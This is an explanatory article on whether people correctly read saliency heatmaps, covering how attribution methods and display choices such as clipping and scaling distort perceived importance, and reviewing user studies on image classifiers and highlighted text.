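# Measuring whether people read saliency heatmaps correctly: user studies and eye tracking

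## What perceptual correspondence means

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each label it knows. People can learn little from reading the network's millions of weights, so researchers use saliency methods, algorithms that score each feature of an input (such as a pixel, region or word) by its influence on the model's output. The array of scores is called a saliency map. People usually view these scores as a heatmap, a picture, often laid over the input, in which stronger colour means higher importance.

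Perceptual correspondence is the degree to which the importance a viewer sees in a heatmap matches the importance the heatmap should convey. It differs from faithfulness, which is the degree to which the pixels with high scores are the ones the model used. A doctor looking at a heatmap over an X-ray depends on both, because the scores must reflect what the model used and the doctor must read them correctly.

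### From the model to the viewer

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, discuss a photograph of a fireboat with jets of water on both sides. A GoogLeNet network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gives the picture the top label "fireboat". Errors can arise at each of the several steps between that label and a viewer's impression of what mattered.

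A saliency method first scores each pixel. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how fast the "fireboat" score changes when that pixel's value changes slightly. Once the network's confidence in a label is high, small pixel changes barely affect the output, so a pixel the network depends on heavily can still get a gradient near zero. This problem is called saturation.

Integrated gradients, the method behind the fireboat heatmap, avoids this by comparing the photograph with a baseline, an input that stands for missing information and is commonly all black. The method fades the baseline into the photograph, accumulates the gradients along the way, and multiplies the total for each pixel by that pixel's distance from the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the formula:

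$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *f* is the model's output for the label, *x* is the photograph, *x'* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all photograph). The attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the photograph and on the baseline.

Grad-CAM works deeper in the network, on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, which are coarse grids that record where the layer responded. It weights each map using the gradients of the label's score with respect to that map, keeps the positive part of the combined result and stretches it to the size of the image. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) compares integrated gradients and Grad-CAM on an image of a fireboat, where the first heatmap looks grainy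 and the second looks smooth. The smoothness comes partly from the stretching, so the soft edge of a Grad-CAM blob is not evidence about individual pixels.

Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the inside of the model. One of them, RISE, adds up many random masks, each weighted by the model's confidence on the masked image. A blank patch can then get an inflated score because it was often visible together with something important. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes this "saliency misattribution" and finds that it adds visual noise to finer maps. Even a viewer who reads such a map perfectly will get a false idea of the model, because the scores themselves are wrong.

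The next step is to merge the colour channels. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so the scores form an array of height by width by three, as Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017) explains. Papers use different rules to reduce the three scores to one, and a viewer can't tell from the finished picture which rule was used. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) takes absolute values and then adds the channels, while *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds the channels and then takes the absolute value. Suppose a pixel scores +4 in red, −4 in green and 0 in blue. The first rule gives it 8, but the second gives it 0, which makes it disappear from the picture. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models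 for data with biological variation* (2024) compares the mean of the channels with their maximum, which for this pixel would be 0 and 4.

The way scores are scaled to brightness can hide much of a heatmap. A screen shows brightness in 256 levels, and the obvious rule is linear, with the highest score getting level 255 and the rest following in proportion. Under this rule, the fireboat heatmap lit up the jets on the left of the photograph but left the jets on the right and the structure of the boat dark. It looked much like a picture of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7% of the total score. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute this to the long tail of the scores. Covering three quarters of the total in this image requires including pixels with scores as low as about one twenty-fifth of the maximum. A pixel with that score gets a level of about 10, which the eye cannot tell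 from black. The pattern held for the three saliency methods the researchers checked across 63 images, where showing 80% of the total would take around 150,000 pixels out of a million.

Their remedy is clipping, which sets every score above the 99th percentile to the 99th-percentile value. In the fireboat image, this cuts the ratio from 25 to 5 and raises the same pixel to a visible level of about 50. However, the top 1% of pixels now look alike. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. Without clipping, a few outliers can make everything else in the map seem about equally important.

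Heatmaps are also hard to compare when software scales each one to its own maximum, because the strongest pixel in every map gets the same shade, even if one map's scores are many times larger than another's. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* proposes one shared scale for the whole set, fixed at the set's 99th percentile. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a concept appears in an image, reports that scaling each image separately substantially raised the activation shown on images that did not contain the concept, so a viewer would see a signal created by the scaling.

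Sundararajan and colleagues start from the principle that a feature with twice the score should look twice as bright. They concede that nobody can guarantee this, because human perception of brightness is not linear and surrounding areas may affect it. A score can also be negative, meaning that the pixel counted against the label. A heatmap that shows only magnitude uses the same colour for evidence for and against the label, so maps from two very different networks can look alike.

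Most heatmaps are overlaid on the image they explain, which can hide what the viewer wants to check. Showing the two side by side keeps the image clear but makes it harder to connect a bright patch to the matching part of the image. Another common design, used in the original paper on integrated gradients, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), multiplies the image's pixels by the scores. Important parts stay visible and the rest goes dark, but a black pixel stays black even if its score is high.

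Some designers also tidy the picture by filling small holes and removing stray specks. That makes shapes easier to see, but if the model relies on a fine, noise-like texture, the tidying removes the true signal.

The perceived signal is what the viewer takes from the result. Designers can compute everything up to this point, but measuring the perceived signal requires human viewers. In an early study, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at saliency maps and judged which of two concepts had mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. We can't tell from this result why they did so poorly. The scores may have been wrong about the network, the drawing may have distorted the scores, or the viewers may have misread an accurate drawing.

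### Two definitions

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues listed perceptual correspondence as one of nine dimensions for comparing saliency methods in *Beyond Faithfulness*, a 2022 draft. They changed the definition in the published version (2023), which is built around "saliency cards", short standard data sheets for individual methods.

The 2022 draft ties the perceived signal to the model's confidence, so if a model is guessing at random, its saliency values should look random too. In the 2023 paper, the question is whether the perceived signal accurately reflects the importance of the features. The paper adds that a good map should contain no visual artefacts that mislead users about the signal.

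The draft's example is a network with random initial weights. It has learned nothing, so by the draft's definition its heatmaps should look like noise. Integrated gradients with a black baseline nevertheless shows an apparent pattern, because near-black regions of the image receive little attribution. In the formula above, a black baseline makes *x'* zero, so each pixel's score is its own brightness multiplied by an averaged gradient. If two pixels have the same averaged gradient but brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.02, the brighter one scores 45 times as much. Over a whole photograph, this leaves a faint copy of the image in the map, and a bright object on a dark background appears as a bright shape. A reader who didn't know the network was untrained could easily conclude that it had found the object.

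This heatmap clearly fails the 2022 definition. Whether it fails the 2023 definition is less certain and depends on what "importance" means. If importance means the scores that the method returned, the viewer has read them correctly, because the bright shape does have the higher scores. The scores may even fairly describe how this useless network gets from its output on a black image to its output on the photograph. The viewer's mistake is to conclude from the shape that the network has learned something. Boggust and colleagues would presumably still fail the heatmap because of their clause about artefacts, but a test that only compared perceived brightness with computed scores would pass it.

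A second case separates the definitions more clearly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a set of handwritten digit images modified so that noise is scattered at random over each one, and the intensity of the noise encodes the digit. A network trained on these images classifies over 99% of them correctly. Its saliency maps look just like those of a network with random weights, because the useful evidence really is scattered everywhere. The article uses the case to question a test that compares trained with untrained networks. Such a map satisfies the 2023 definition, because a viewer who sees scattered specks and concludes that importance is scattered has understood it. It fails the 2022 definition, because the network is nearly always right (and presumably confident) while its map looks random.

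The 2023 wording seems the better basis for measurement. Confidence is one number for a whole prediction, while importance is a pattern over the image, so a heatmap could match confidence only loosely. A model that uses evidence spread across the image would fail however well people read its maps. The draft's idea still has one valuable use. A heatmap from an untrained network is a null map, known in advance to carry no information about learned behaviour, so any learned pattern a viewer reports in it is an error.

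### Faithfulness, plausibility and minimality

Perceptual correspondence is closely related to three other properties, and papers on saliency often conflate the four. Unlike perceptual correspondence, the other three don't require anyone to read a heatmap correctly. Faithfulness is how accurately a saliency map reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well the map agrees with what people think should matter. A map is minimal if it gives significant scores to few features beyond the necessary ones.

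Sundararajan and colleagues make similar distinctions when they list reasons a person may find an explanation hard to understand. The model may reason differently from the person, in which case a faithful map will look implausible. The saliency method may distort the model's operation, which is a failure of faithfulness. Or the way the map is drawn may distort the scores, which weakens perceptual correspondence even if the scores are faithful to the model.

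*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses another set of altered digits, in which the brightness of a patch in the top left corner of each image encodes the digit. A network trained on these images relies heavily on the patch, as the paper confirms by removing it. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that uses training images as baselines, correctly highlights the patch. A plain edge detector outlines the digit instead. Most people would call the outline the better explanation, even though the edge detector ignores the network.

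Boggust and colleagues point out that a fracture often appears on an X-ray as a black line in the bone. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, so the saliency map marks the fracture as unimportant even when the model used it. Boggust repeats the warning in MIT News' *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models*, noting that black areas can be meaningful to clinicians.

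| Case | Faithful | Plausible | Minimal | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireboat scores drawn without clipping; the viewer takes every dark area to be unimportant | yes | yes | no | no |
| Fracture scored zero because of a black baseline; the viewer sees that the line has no score | no | no | either | yes |
| Digit outline from an edge detector, for a network that uses the corner patch; the viewer sees high scores on the outline | no | yes | no | yes |
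| Corner patch lit by expected gradients; the viewer sees high scores in the corner | yes | no | yes | yes |

The last column gives an assumed reading of each picture, and the fireboat row also assumes that the scores are right about the network. In the fireboat example, the viewer misreads a faithful map, so clipping might help but a better saliency method would not. In the fracture example, the viewer correctly reads an unfaithful map, so changing the palette or scaling would not help. Both viewers end up with a false belief about the model, so a designer cannot tell from a study that checks only the final belief whether to fix the saliency method or the display.

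The edge detector shows the danger of asking people which heatmap they like. If a viewer prefers the outline, we learn what they think about digits, but nothing about the network or how well they read scores.

### Who needs it

Researchers still show people heatmaps of this kind. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) reports an online study from June and July 2025 in which participants looked at artworks and used the mouse to mark the regions they thought relevant to a label such as "convex mirror" or "Virgin Mary". For each pair of image and label, they then ranked seven saliency maps, each made by a different method, including Grad-CAM. The ranking measures plausibility, meaning how well the maps agree with the participants' own idea of the right region. A participant could rank all seven maps sensibly and still misjudge how strongly any of them scored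 the mirror. Because this was a research exercise, it provides little evidence of how often people see heatmaps in finished products.

How much a misreading matters depends on what the viewer does next. For their 2023 paper, Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people for 30 to 60 minutes each. Eight had used saliency methods. The ninth, a radiologist, had not used them but was interested in them for medical decisions. Three rated perceptual correspondence essential, three nice to have, and three unimportant.

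The three people who called perceptual correspondence essential were the radiologist, a researcher who studies model fairness and works with doctors and clinicians, and a developer who evaluates saliency methods and studies how users respond to them. The radiologist expected a heatmap to suggest which parts of a diagnostic image to examine. The paper does not quote his reason for the rating, but its general argument fits his case. In a high-risk setting, a misleading signal could give the user an unwarranted justification for a decision or lead them in the wrong direction. Although the radiologist wanted a true signal, he preferred some noise in medical images because it helped him deal with uncertainty, according to MIT News.

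The opposite case was a machine learning researcher who computes saliency maps for every input in a dataset and aggregates statistics over them. Speed mattered more to this researcher than perceptual correspondence, because a slow method would delay every round of model design and an odd artefact in one map should disappear in the average. More fundamentally, someone who feeds the scores straight into a statistic doesn't look at the maps, so they can't misread them.

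The ratings did not follow who looks at individual heatmaps. The other two who called the property unimportant were a researcher who inspects saliency visually during training and a developer whose methods help users examine a few maps by eye. A consultant whose clients have no background in machine learning, and who might seem to have the most reason to worry about misreading, rated it only nice to have. Nine people are too few to explain these differences, and the radiologist's ratings are not quite comparable with the others' because he discussed five attributes and they discussed ten. The eight experienced users also said that they had chosen methods that were popular in earlier work. They could hardly have chosen by perceptual correspondence, since Boggust and colleagues found far less research on how to measure it than on other attributes.

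The case for ignoring perceptual correspondence in large-scale work relies on averaging to remove artefacts, but the 2023 paper notes that averaging does this only when they occur arbitrarily. A black baseline's effect is not arbitrary, because it lowers the scores of dark pixels in every image. In a set of X-rays, where dark areas tend to fall in similar places, averaging would preserve this effect.

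## What has been measured instead

Few tests of saliency methods concern perceptual correspondence. In a 2023 paper, Boggust and colleagues sorted 33 published tests by the property each one measures. Fifteen concern input sensitivity, which is whether the scores respond properly when the input changes. Eight concern the response to changes in the network, three concern minimality, and two concern the response to changed labels. The remaining five come under perceptual correspondence, but in all five the researcher works from the stored scores, and no one looks at a finished heatmap and reports what it shows.

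The 2022 draft of the same paper has a similar gap. It describes 12 saliency methods and leaves the entry on perceptual correspondence blank for six of them. Most of the other six entries are about the algorithm. The entry for SHAP, which divides credit among features by a rule from game theory, is that features with no effect on the model get a score of zero. Only the entry for XRAI, which scores whole regions, refers to people. It cites earlier work in which people found regions easier to interpret than pixels.

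Boggust and colleagues suggested in the draft that the property might be hard to measure because measuring it requires user studies. They proposed using research on human vision to design standard ways to determine when people see a strong signal in a saliency map. Whether user studies are the obstacle depends on what researchers have done instead, both in the five tests and in their user studies.

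### Five tests that use only the scores

| Test | What the researcher computes | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Luminosity calibration | Correlation between an area's score and the effect of masking it | The network's response to masking |
| Pointing game | Whether the highest score falls on the object | An annotated object |
| Mean overlap | Shared area of the high-scoring region and a drawn region | A region drawn by a person |
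| Localization utility | How well high scores pick out an abnormality in a medical image | The marked abnormality |
| Plausibility for text | Whether high scores fall on the expected words | The words that people think should matter |

Luminosity calibration sounds closest to a test of perception. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère proposed it in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) to fix a weakness in two popular measures, deletion and insertion. In deletion, the researcher masks the image bit by bit, starting with the areas that have the highest saliency scores, and tracks how the network's score for the label changes. In insertion, the researcher reveals the areas in the same order. Both measures use only the ranking of the saliency scores, so four areas with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would get the same result as four with 0.9, 0.89, 0.88 and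 0.1, although the two heatmaps would look quite different.

Gomez and colleagues therefore use the values as well. At each step *k*, they mask an area with saliency score *s<sub>k</sub>* and record *v<sub>k</sub>*, the change in the class score. They then compute the linear correlation between the two lists, which in its standard form is:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (s_k-\bar{s})(v_k-\bar{v})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (s_k-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (v_k-\bar{v})^2}}$$

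The bars stand for averages. A second version starts from a blurred image and gradually reveals it. In both versions, a correlation near 1 means that the effect on the network rises almost linearly with the saliency score.

Suppose four patches of an image have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and masking them lowers the class score by 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The correlation is about 0.997, so the map is almost perfectly calibrated. If a designer then clips the display at 0.5, the first two patches get the same colour, and a viewer can't tell that the network depends much more on one than on the other. The correlation is still 0.997, because the calculation uses the unclipped scores.

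Running the calculation on the displayed values would only partly solve this. With values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.90, which is still high for a picture that hides the difference between the two most important patches. A linear correlation also stays the same when every value is multiplied by the same positive number. If the designer dimmed the original picture to a twentieth of its brightness, the correlation would still be 0.997, but the strongest patch would have a level of about 11 out of 255, close to the level of 10 that Sundararajan and colleagues considered indistinguishable from black.

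Luminosity calibration therefore tests faithfulness, since it judges the scores against the network's own response to masking. *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (2022) calls these correlations objective because they don't involve a human. It makes an exception for sparsity, which measures how concentrated the scores are, because its inventors claim that people find concentrated maps easier to interpret. But sparsity is still calculated from the scores, so computing it doesn't test that claim.

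The other four tests involve human judgement, but people give it before anyone draws a heatmap. In the pointing game, annotators mark where the object is, and the researcher checks whether the saliency map's highest score falls on it. For mean overlap, the researcher thresholds the saliency map to get a region, then divides the area it shares with the human-drawn region by the total area the two cover. If a radiologist outlines 100 pixels, the map's region has 80 and the two share 60, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. Every pixel that passes the threshold counts equally, however faint or bright it would look on the screen.

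A map can also score worse on these tests because it is faithful to the classifier. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe an earlier experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a biased classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Only the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so the classifier came to rely on snow. If a saliency method gives the snow the highest scores and a viewer concludes that the classifier is using the snow, the map is faithful and the viewer has read it correctly.

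An annotator who marks the wolf, however, will outline the animal. The pointing game then records a miss for the correct heatmap, and its overlap with the outlined region is close to zero. A heatmap that wrongly highlighted the wolf would pass both tests and hide the classifier's fault. Agreement with human-drawn regions can therefore serve as a proxy for faithfulness only when the model relies on the same regions as people, and even then it does not show whether a viewer could read the heatmap.

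### User studies that measure decisions

Many user studies of heatmaps measure what people decide after looking at them. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked whether heatmaps help people predict what an image classifier will do, reasoning that someone who understands a system should be able to predict its output. They trained a VGG16 network, a standard design for image classification, to recognise 20 kinds of object. They did not maximise its accuracy because they wanted to see whether people could learn the network's limitations as well as its strengths.

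The 64 participants, all with a technical background, each judged 14 photographs. They predicted whether the network would detect a cat in seven of them and a horse in the other seven. In each set of seven, the network had correctly detected the animal in three photographs, missed it in two and falsely detected it in two. With each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images and the network's result for each of those images. They received £8, plus 50p for each correct prediction.

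The researchers divided the participants into four groups. Two groups saw a heatmap beside each training image, and two did not. Within each pair, one group also saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a saliency method that traces the output back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. No one saw a heatmap of the photograph they had to judge, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples to a new image.

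Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without, a gain of less than one extra photograph in 14. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.045, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 4.5% of the time if heatmaps had no effect). The bar charts had no significant effect, and neither heatmaps nor bar charts changed how confident people felt.

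People had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its correct detections but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses, when guessing would give 50%. They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, although it was right on only six of the 14 photographs.

The paper's conclusion gives higher accuracy figures for the network's mistakes, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses, without explaining the change. These may be the results for participants who saw heatmaps. Combined with 79.4% on correct detections, they give an overall accuracy of 60.6%, almost exactly that group's score. If this is right, nearly all the benefit came from photographs that the network got wrong, and accuracy on its misses rose from about 30% to 44%. Relying heavily on this would be risky, because Alqaraawi and colleagues warn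 that their design does not support conclusions about each kind of result separately. They had not fully balanced the order of the tasks, and they included no photographs where the network correctly reported that an animal was absent.

In another part of the experiment, which comes closer to measuring perceptual correspondence, participants listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. The heatmaps changed what people noticed. Among participants who saw them, 83.9% of the features named were ones a saliency map could highlight, such as legs or the animal's outline. The figure was 54.6% among the others, who more often mentioned general properties such as background or colour.

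However, the researchers counted any feature that a saliency map could highlight, even if the maps that the person saw had not highlighted it. Someone who wrote "ears" after seeing maps that highlighted the legs raised the percentage as much as someone who wrote "legs". To measure accuracy, the researchers would have had to compare each answer with the saliency scores in the maps that the person saw.

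Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviews 68 user studies from 52 publications that measured how saliency maps affect people's performance on image tasks. Of these, 47 included a comparison with no explanation. Performance was better with saliency maps than without in 26 of the 47, no different in 33 and worse in 14. The numbers add up to more than 47 because results could differ between conditions within a study. Müller cautions against reading too much into these counts, which do not reflect how large or consistent the effects were. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

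Heatmaps helped more often when people had to judge the AI than when they had to judge the image. They helped most consistently when people were looking for bias. In two studies, for example, participants who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, although they did not reject it completely. Tests based on human-drawn regions are least suitable for this task, because a map that exposes a background cue gets a lower score.

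Heatmaps rarely helped people classify images themselves, even when those people were experts. In one medical study, heatmaps improved diagnosis only when disease was present, but they also led doctors to find disease in normal images. In tasks about the AI, heatmaps tended to help when the AI was wrong, while in tasks about the image they helped only when it was right. The choice of saliency method had surprisingly little effect by comparison.

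### Why a null result is hard to interpret

A simple model shows how little we can learn about reading from these decisions. Suppose a fraction *r* of viewers read a heatmap correctly, and a correct reading raises the chance of a right decision by *u*. Suppose also that a misreading does no harm. The average gain is then:

$$\text{gain} = r \times u$$

The gain is zero if nobody reads the heatmap correctly, or if everybody does but the information is useless for the task. A designer should try another display in the first case and another kind of explanation in the second, but the study gives the same result for both. A small gain is also ambiguous. The 5.6 points that Alqaraawi and colleagues found could mean that everyone read the maps correctly and gained an average of 5.6 points from doing so, or that only 28% did and gained an average of 20.

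Some of the null effects in the review plausibly arose because the heatmaps lacked information useful for the task. In one experiment, an AI often confused two similar species of fox, and heatmaps did not help people predict which species it would choose. Müller suggests that the maps looked almost identical whether the AI was right or wrong, so even someone who read them perfectly would have had to guess. In another experiment, people estimated exact ages from faces. They presumably already knew where to look, but heatmaps could not show them how to turn wrinkles into a number of years.

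In the age experiment, people did equally well with normal and distorted heatmaps. They may have ignored both, or they may have read both accurately and found neither useful. Task accuracy would be the same in either case, so it does not measure how well people read the maps.

The task set by Alqaraawi and colleagues involves even more steps between reading a heatmap and making a decision. When the network misses an animal, its heatmap usually highlights very little, so even a correct reading gives the viewer almost no information. The network may also respond to lighting or contrast, which a heatmap cannot show because they don't belong to any particular pixels. A viewer who correctly sees that the legs mattered in the examples must still guess how much they will matter in a new photograph, where the horse may be facing another way, and could guess wrong.

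People can also make better decisions without reading the heatmap correctly. According to Müller, people tend to infer that the AI is right when a heatmap highlights an informative area, and several studies found that heatmaps made people agree with the AI more. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a person who always agrees with it will also be right 80% of the time, without judging which area scored highest. Contrary to the simple model, misreadings can also do harm, so an average showing no effect may hide gains for some viewers and losses for others.

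Researchers could separate these explanations better by keeping the scores fixed and changing only how they draw them, because any change in decisions would then have to come from how people responded to the picture. Müller found only two studies that compared different visualisations. In one, radiologists looking for bone fractures were more accurate with ordinary heatmaps than with a red and blue scheme, but only among those with less expertise. The colours in that scheme also depended on whether a fracture was present, so the two pictures did not carry quite the same information. The other study found no difference between showing importance as a heatmap and with blur.

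### Whether user studies are the obstacle

Some evidence supports the idea that researchers avoid measuring perceptual correspondence because it requires user studies. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call such studies "costly and often task-specific" in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, and their framework is an example of what researchers can do without them.

People rarely want to know only why a model chose "husky". They may want to know why it chose "husky" and not "shih-tzu", or why it classified the animal as a dog at all. A map that highlights the texture of the fur might explain the choice between the two breeds but not why the model chose a dog over a cat. Viewers who aren't told which choice the map explains may misinterpret it, even if they correctly see which pixels have high scores.

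One could test this by showing people a map and asking which question they think it answers. Elisha and colleagues instead propose four metrics that measure how the network's output changes when they hide parts of the image. One of these, the Contrastive Contrastivity Score, applies to a map that explains why the network prefers class *B* to class *A*. The researchers black out the highest-scoring 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. After each step they subtract the network's probability for *B* from its probability for *A*, and they summarise the results as an area under a curve:

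$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\,[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)]$$

Here *x<sub>α</sub>* is the image with the top fraction *α* of pixels blacked out, and *f<sub>A</sub>* and *f<sub>B</sub>* are the two probabilities. If the map correctly identifies the pixels that favour *B*, hiding them should raise the probability of *A* relative to *B*, so a higher score is better. The other three metrics use the same kind of masking for comparisons that involve groups of classes, such as "car" and "truck".

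The paper's title calls the framework "human aligned", but only the questions come from the human side. All four metrics judge a heatmap by the network's output after masking, so they measure faithfulness. They don't test whether viewers read the heatmap correctly or whether it agrees with human judgement.

Computed metrics are much easier to apply on a large scale than user studies. Elisha and colleagues tested five saliency methods on four networks and three sets of images, for 60 combinations in all. Alqaraawi and colleagues used 64 participants to test one saliency method on one network with two kinds of animal. Based on the advertised rates and the average number of correct predictions, they would have paid participants about £770 in total. Running a separate study of that size for each of the 60 combinations would take 3,840 participants and about £46,000, not including the researchers'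 time.

That may explain why nobody runs a user study for every new saliency method, but not why studies of reading are so rare. Many research groups could afford a single study at £770 for participants, and Müller's review found 68 user studies of saliency maps, counting only those that measured performance. It excluded studies in which people evaluated visualisations or researchers measured understanding, so the full number must be higher. At least 42 of the 68 used laypeople, mostly recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace. A basic test of reading could use similar participants.

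The choice of question probably matters more than the cost. Some researchers argue that user studies should measure whether an explanation is useful, since people often trust or like heatmaps that don't improve their performance. That is a good reason to measure people's decisions rather than their opinions, but it leads researchers to skip measuring whether viewers understand what the heatmap means.

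Decisions also have known correct answers, such as whether the network detected the cat or whether the patient has a fracture. To test reading, the researcher must first settle what a viewer should learn from the heatmap, which the two definitions by Boggust and colleagues leave open. If viewers should learn the importance scores, the saliency map already contains the correct answers. With the four patches above, a researcher could ask people which of the first two had the higher score. They should find this easy with the original display and have to guess once the designer has clipped the display at 0.5.

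## Experiments on reading importance from highlighted text

Text allows a direct test of whether people read saliency correctly, because a sentence has only a few features, each with a clear boundary. A researcher can shade each word according to a known score, ask people how important a word was to the model, and compare their answers with the scores. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. People's answers followed the shading closely, but they also depended on things that should not matter, such as word length.

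### How the rating test works

In the main experiment, 50 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, in random order. They were told that the task was sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a review is positive or negative. Each word had a red background, and a deeper red meant a higher score. For example, the question under "Great Service, Thanks Don." was "How important (1-7) do you think the word "Don" was to the model?" The scale ran from "not important at all" to "very important".

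The researchers gave every word a random score between 0 and 1 and drew new scores for each participant, so "Don" could be deep red for one person and almost white for another. Because no model produced the scores, faithfulness to a model could not affect the results.

Participants rated one word per sentence, so that one rating would not influence another in the same sentence. They had no practice round because the researchers wanted to see whether participants' reading changed with experience. After removing very slow answers and words of 20 or more characters, the researchers had 7,442 ratings.

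No rating is the correct one for a given shade, since nothing dictates that a score of 0.5 should get a 4. Instead of counting errors, Schuff and colleagues checked whether words with the same score got different ratings for irrelevant reasons. They used an ordinal generalised additive mixed model, a statistical model that explains each rating by a hidden importance value, *h*. In simplified form:

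$$h = f_1(\text{score}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + p + q$$

Each *f* is a smooth curve estimated from the ratings. If the curve for word length is flat, length made no difference to the ratings after accounting for the other terms in the model. The terms *p* and *q* allow for differences between participants and between sentences, such as a person who rates everything highly or reacts strongly to colour. The full model also includes combinations of factors. Six cut points divide the hidden scale into the seven ratings. In this experiment, values from 3.29 to 5.15 corresponded to a 4 and values from 5.15 to 7.10 to a 5, so one rating point covered about two units on the hidden scale.

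### What changed the ratings

The saliency score had by far the largest effect on participants' ratings. Ratings rose as the red deepened, except near the maximum, so participants clearly used the heatmap. Five other factors also changed the ratings.

Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. All the letters had the same width, so an eight-letter word had twice as much red area as a four-letter word of the same shade. Schuff and colleagues suggest that this extra area caused the rise, but they leave part of the later fall unexplained.

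People gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences. They also rated a word lower when more of its neighbours were a deeper red, even if its own shade was the same. Ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences, perhaps because people started cautiously to leave room for stronger colours. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their shade alone would predict.

The paper plots these five effects as curves on the hidden scale and does not convert them into rating points. In a second experiment, 25 German speakers gave 3,750 ratings of words in German sentences, this time for a model that supposedly checked facts. Some effects in this experiment can be converted using the published numbers. One rating point equaled about 1.7 hidden units on average. A capital first letter added 0.41 units, or about a quarter of a point. Putting the whole word in capitals added 1.91 units,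 or just over a point, but the standard error was 0.96, so the true effect could be close to zero or more than two points.

Grammar also affected the ratings. Time expressions such as "today" were rated about one point higher than punctuation marks of the same shade, and numerals about 0.8 points higher. The researchers suspect this is because times and numbers help people judge whether a statement is factual. If so, participants' own ideas about fact-checking affected their ratings.

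The German experiment confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and display order, but not of rank. In a third experiment, 60 new participants saw English reviews shaded with integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment model. Word length and rank again affected the ratings, but sentence length and display order did not.

### Correcting the shading or using bars

The third experiment also tested two remedies. Each participant saw 50 sentences with the original shading, 50 with corrected shading and 50 with bars.

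The correction uses the statistical model from the first experiment to predict how people will misread each word. It computes the word's expected hidden importance in its actual sentence, *h*<sub>actual</sub>, and the importance that the same score would have in a fixed reference context, *h*<sub>ref</sub>. The predicted bias is:

$$b = h_{\text{actual}} - h_{\text{ref}}$$

The algorithm makes the word paler if *b* is positive and darker if it is negative. Changing one shade can alter the rank of every other word, so the algorithm goes through the sentence many times, making smaller and smaller changes. In a review that began "many thanks", it made "thanks" paler and the rest of the text darker. It removed 84.3% of the predicted bias in "I remain unhappy." That figure comes from the same model that predicted the bias, so it doesn't show that people read the new shading better.

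The bars appear apart from the text. Each word has the same amount of space for its bar, whatever its length, and the top and bottom of that space mark scores of 1 and 0.

The table shows which factors significantly affected the ratings under each display, with p-values in brackets.

| Factor | Original shading | Corrected shading | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes (<0.0001) | yes (0.021) | no (0.38) |
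| Rank of the score in the sentence | yes (0.0002) | yes (<0.0001) | yes (<0.0001) |
| Word frequency | yes (<0.0001) | yes (<0.0001) | yes (<0.0001) |
| Display order | no (0.26) | no (0.64) | yes (0.025) |
| Sentence length | no (0.23) | yes (<0.0001) | no (0.90) |
| Sentiment | no (0.063) | yes (0.002) | no (0.051) |
| Word position | no (0.98) | no (0.96) | yes (0.017) |
| Capitalisation | no (0.43) | yes (0.025) | no (0.45) |

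With bars, the estimated curve for word length became almost flat, as the researchers had hoped. Bars did not remove the effect of rank, although the researchers had expected fixed end points to help. People presumably still compared the bars with each other.

The case for the correction is weaker. The original shading showed no significant effect of display order in this experiment, so there was little for the correction to remove. Schuff and colleagues still credit it with removing that effect, because the display-order curve also became almost flat. The correction also replaced one word-length distortion with another, and ratings under it depended on sentence length, sentiment and capitalisation.

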